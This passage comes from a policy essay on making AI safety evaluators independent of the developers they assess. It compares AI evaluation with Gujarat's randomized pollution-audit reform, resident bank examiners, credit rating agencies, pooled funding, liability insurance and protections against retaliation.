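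That system already had formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But the plants chose and paid them, and the usual price didn't cover the cost of taking the samples. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

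The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for an audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced checks on 20% of readings |
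| Pay for accuracy | None | Bonuses in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Pollution from the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

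Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped. They think the parts support each other. For example, well-paid auditors might still take bribes if nobody checked their work, and checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would pay a levy.

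### Which parts could work for AI

Central payment is the easiest part of Gujarat's audit scheme to copy, but it would help least on its own, because METR already refuses developers' money and developers' main leverage is over access. Gujarat's plants had to admit an auditor or risk closure. A pooled fund for AI evaluators would need a similar rule, or a developer could refuse the evaluator the fund had chosen.

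Random assignment is harder when few groups are qualified. With two or three candidates, a developer could guess which one would be chosen, and the draw might pick a group that knows little about the risk in question. But most of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice away from the developer, and an outside body could do that by matching evaluators to the task. Anthropic, for example, chose Accenture, which also has a large business helping companies use Anthropic's models. An outside body might well have picked a firm with less business at stake.

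Repeat checks are promising for AI evaluations, but a second group should recheck part of every assessment because there are so few of them. If a Gujarat auditor falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes two large assessments a year would face only a 36% chance of any check that year.

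An AI evaluation is easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, which vary from day to day, because a developer can store a version of a model and let a second team test exactly the same one. The second team could also reread a random sample of the transcripts. These checks could not confirm a judgment such as "catastrophic risk is low", since experts can reasonably disagree about what the same transcripts mean.

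Of these reforms, paying evaluators for accuracy is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, so evaluators' estimates can't be checked against it. If evaluators instead earned bonuses for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to give the expected answer.

Even honest AI evaluations might not change developers' behavior the way the audits changed the plants' behavior. The Gujarat regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity, and someone would also need the authority to act on an AI evaluator's findings.

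### The record of resident bank examiners

In an essay quoted by Gyges, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Large American banks have had government examiners in their offices for decades. An examiner of a national bank can inspect all its affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank has to pay for the supervision. METR has no such powers at Anthropic.

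Examiners with these powers have still deferred to banks. In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what its supervisors had done wrong before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that excessive deference to banks made examiners less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. Some staff thought they would get more information by avoiding confrontation, even though examiners had a legal right to that information.

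Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest and said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed fired her after seven months and denied that the finding was the reason. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding which account was true. As with the intelligence analysts, an examiner can be protected from the bank and still depend on her own agency for her job.

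Compulsory fees do not ensure strict oversight if companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a mortgage lender could change regulators by changing its type of charter. Countrywide did this in 2007, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw. More than a tenth of the agency's revenue came from one bank, Washington Mutual. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the agency's examiners had recorded over 500 serious deficiencies at that bank in five years, but the agency had not forced it to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

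Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) could compare federal and state bank examiners directly because the two take turns examining many American banks under identical rules. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

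Bank examiners still seem to restrain risk-taking. In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its examiners. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the institutions it oversaw then took more risks. Embedded AI evaluators could likewise do some good even if they are too polite, but the banking record gives little reason to expect that placing them inside a company will make them tough.

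### What current law requires

Most existing rules leave the appointment of evaluators to developers:

| Rule or proposal | What it provides | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted 2026 | Annual audits of large developers from 2028 | The developer |
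| Connecticut pilot, enacted 2026 | Up to five approved verifiers, voluntary for companies | The company, from the approved list |
| FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress | Assessment of the largest developers every six months | The developer, from licensed verifiers |

The European code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code, as quoted by GovAI, requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators." A signatory can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found no one suitable. The act goes further in one respect, by letting the European Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do the work.

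Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, although the developer hires them. The audit covers compliance with the part of the law that requires a published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could probably pass. At the national level, Anthropic explains that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but this is only a pledge.

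It is unclear whether California's SB 813 became law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists it as enacted in September 2026, while LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says it failed. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use them.

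### Licensed verifiers and pooled funding

Many of these laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, describes how government would set the safety outcomes, licensed experts would compete to verify them, and companies that opted in would gain public trust and legal clarity. This separates those who write the standard from those who test against it. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and that system failed because the plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

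Credit ratings failed in a similar way before 2008. Banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that an independently governed administrator select and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

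The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this spending, which would make the reserve the closest AI counterpart to the repeat checks in Gujarat. Evaluators would receive the same pay whatever they concluded, with no bonus for finding more failures.

Other industries have tried parts of this plan. American public companies must pay fees to fund the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time.

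The plan matches the Gujarat evidence better than any other current AI proposal. It is far from ready because many of the bodies it needs do not exist, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the group work for organizations that evaluate AI, which could benefit from such a fund.

### Insurance in place of hired auditors

LawAI proposes replacing auditors hired by developers with compulsory liability insurance. Developers could still shop around for easy terms, but an insurer that offered them would have to pay the claim if a model caused harm, whereas a lenient auditor might only lose some reputation.

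Insurers may also care about harms that individual companies neglect. A separate LawAI post gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner has too little reason to pay for fire resistance because some of the benefit goes to the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from the neighbors' protection too. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that helps them all.

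This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because policies have limits. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. Halving the chance would save society an average of $50 million a year, but the insurer only $500,000. The insurer would therefore lose money by paying for a safety measure that did this for $10 million a year, even though the measure would save society five times its cost.

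CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Insurers would therefore still need evaluators, and compulsory insurance would mainly change who hires them. That could be a real improvement if insurers bore enough of the loss.

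Some of this could happen without a new law. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded the auditing institute AVERI, suggests in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that business customers, insurers or investors might demand audits. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and some employees of leading AI developers. METR refuses donations from such employees, so even groups that promote independence differ on which funding they accept.

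### Appeals, boards and protection from retaliation

Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an evaluator who could not get the necessary evidence could appeal to a neutral arbitrator, whose decision would be binding. The developer could propose other evidence that answered the same question. EU law already lets large online platforms make similar proposals when researchers request their data. If the evidence never arrived, "insufficient evidence" would count as a formal finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

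Most current proposals rely on the developer's own board. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with directors. GovAI proposes sending serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, then to a government agency if the company does not act. It would also require the developer to publish which recommendations it accepted.

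Board members can act faster than a regulator, and letting evaluators report to them directly prevents managers from softening bad news. But boards also answer for the company's commercial success, so an appeal to one resembles a complaint to the intelligence ombudsman, who works for the director. The right to appeal to a government agency would matter most when the board already knew about the problem and wanted to launch anyway.

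Evaluators also need protection after they report unfavorable findings. The forum asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after such a report. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This would protect them from lawsuits by developers, but also from lawsuits by people harmed by a careless evaluation, who might have a fair claim. A narrower rule could block only lawsuits by the developer.

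California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives some protection to employees who assess risks. Large developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law does not clearly protect outside evaluators, or employees who share ordinary concerns with them, as some of the staff OpenAI dismissed in 2026 might have done. European whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, but neither law requires a developer to invite an evaluator back.

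### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Independent evaluation would be expensive, but the largest developers, which spend billions on computing, could probably afford it. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that a month of intensive investigation requires about $2 million of computing. At that rate, a permanent team of ten, with salaries and overheads of $500,000 each, would cost about $29 million a year. That would ruin many startups, so fees should rise with a company's size and the risks of its models.

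Expertise is a more difficult problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff. A public administrator might choose evaluators less well than a developer that knows the field well, especially at first. Paying for training and letting new groups recheck parts of established evaluators' work before they lead an assessment would both help. In the meantime, a strict ban on evaluators who have worked for a developer could leave hardly any qualified people.

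Developers can reasonably worry about admitting outside evaluators who might later work for a competitor. Besides vetting and limits on what leaves the premises, GovAI suggests a waiting period before evaluators join another company. The body that appoints evaluators could vet them itself, and the developer could have a right to object on security grounds. The developer should have to support any objection with evidence, because otherwise it could use secrecy as a pretext to regain control over who evaluates it.

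### Pressure from governments

Taking appointments away from developers usually means giving them to a government, which may also want particular answers. An administration promoting its AI industry might favor lenient verifiers, and one quarreling with a company might favor harsh ones. Neither would need to give an order, because verifiers would know that the government grants and renews their licenses. The 2025 dismissals and the changed remits of the British and American AI institutes are reasons to take this risk seriously.

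Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to insulate the licensing body from political changes and suggest that it need not be part of government. In the United States, for example, a nonprofit accredits engineering degrees. It would also help to give the body's leaders fixed terms, publish the reasons for every appointment and removal, and provide funding that does not depend on an annual budget vote. Each of these measures makes interference harder to hide, though the inspectors general had some of the same protections.

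Dividing the power to appoint evaluators among several authorities would be safer, because a government or developer that wanted to control the findings would have to influence all of them. The history of bank regulation suggests that AI developers should face these authorities in turn and not choose between them. Weak supervision attracted business when lenders could choose among regulators. When federal and state examiners took turns at the same bank, the differences between their ratings exposed the leniency.
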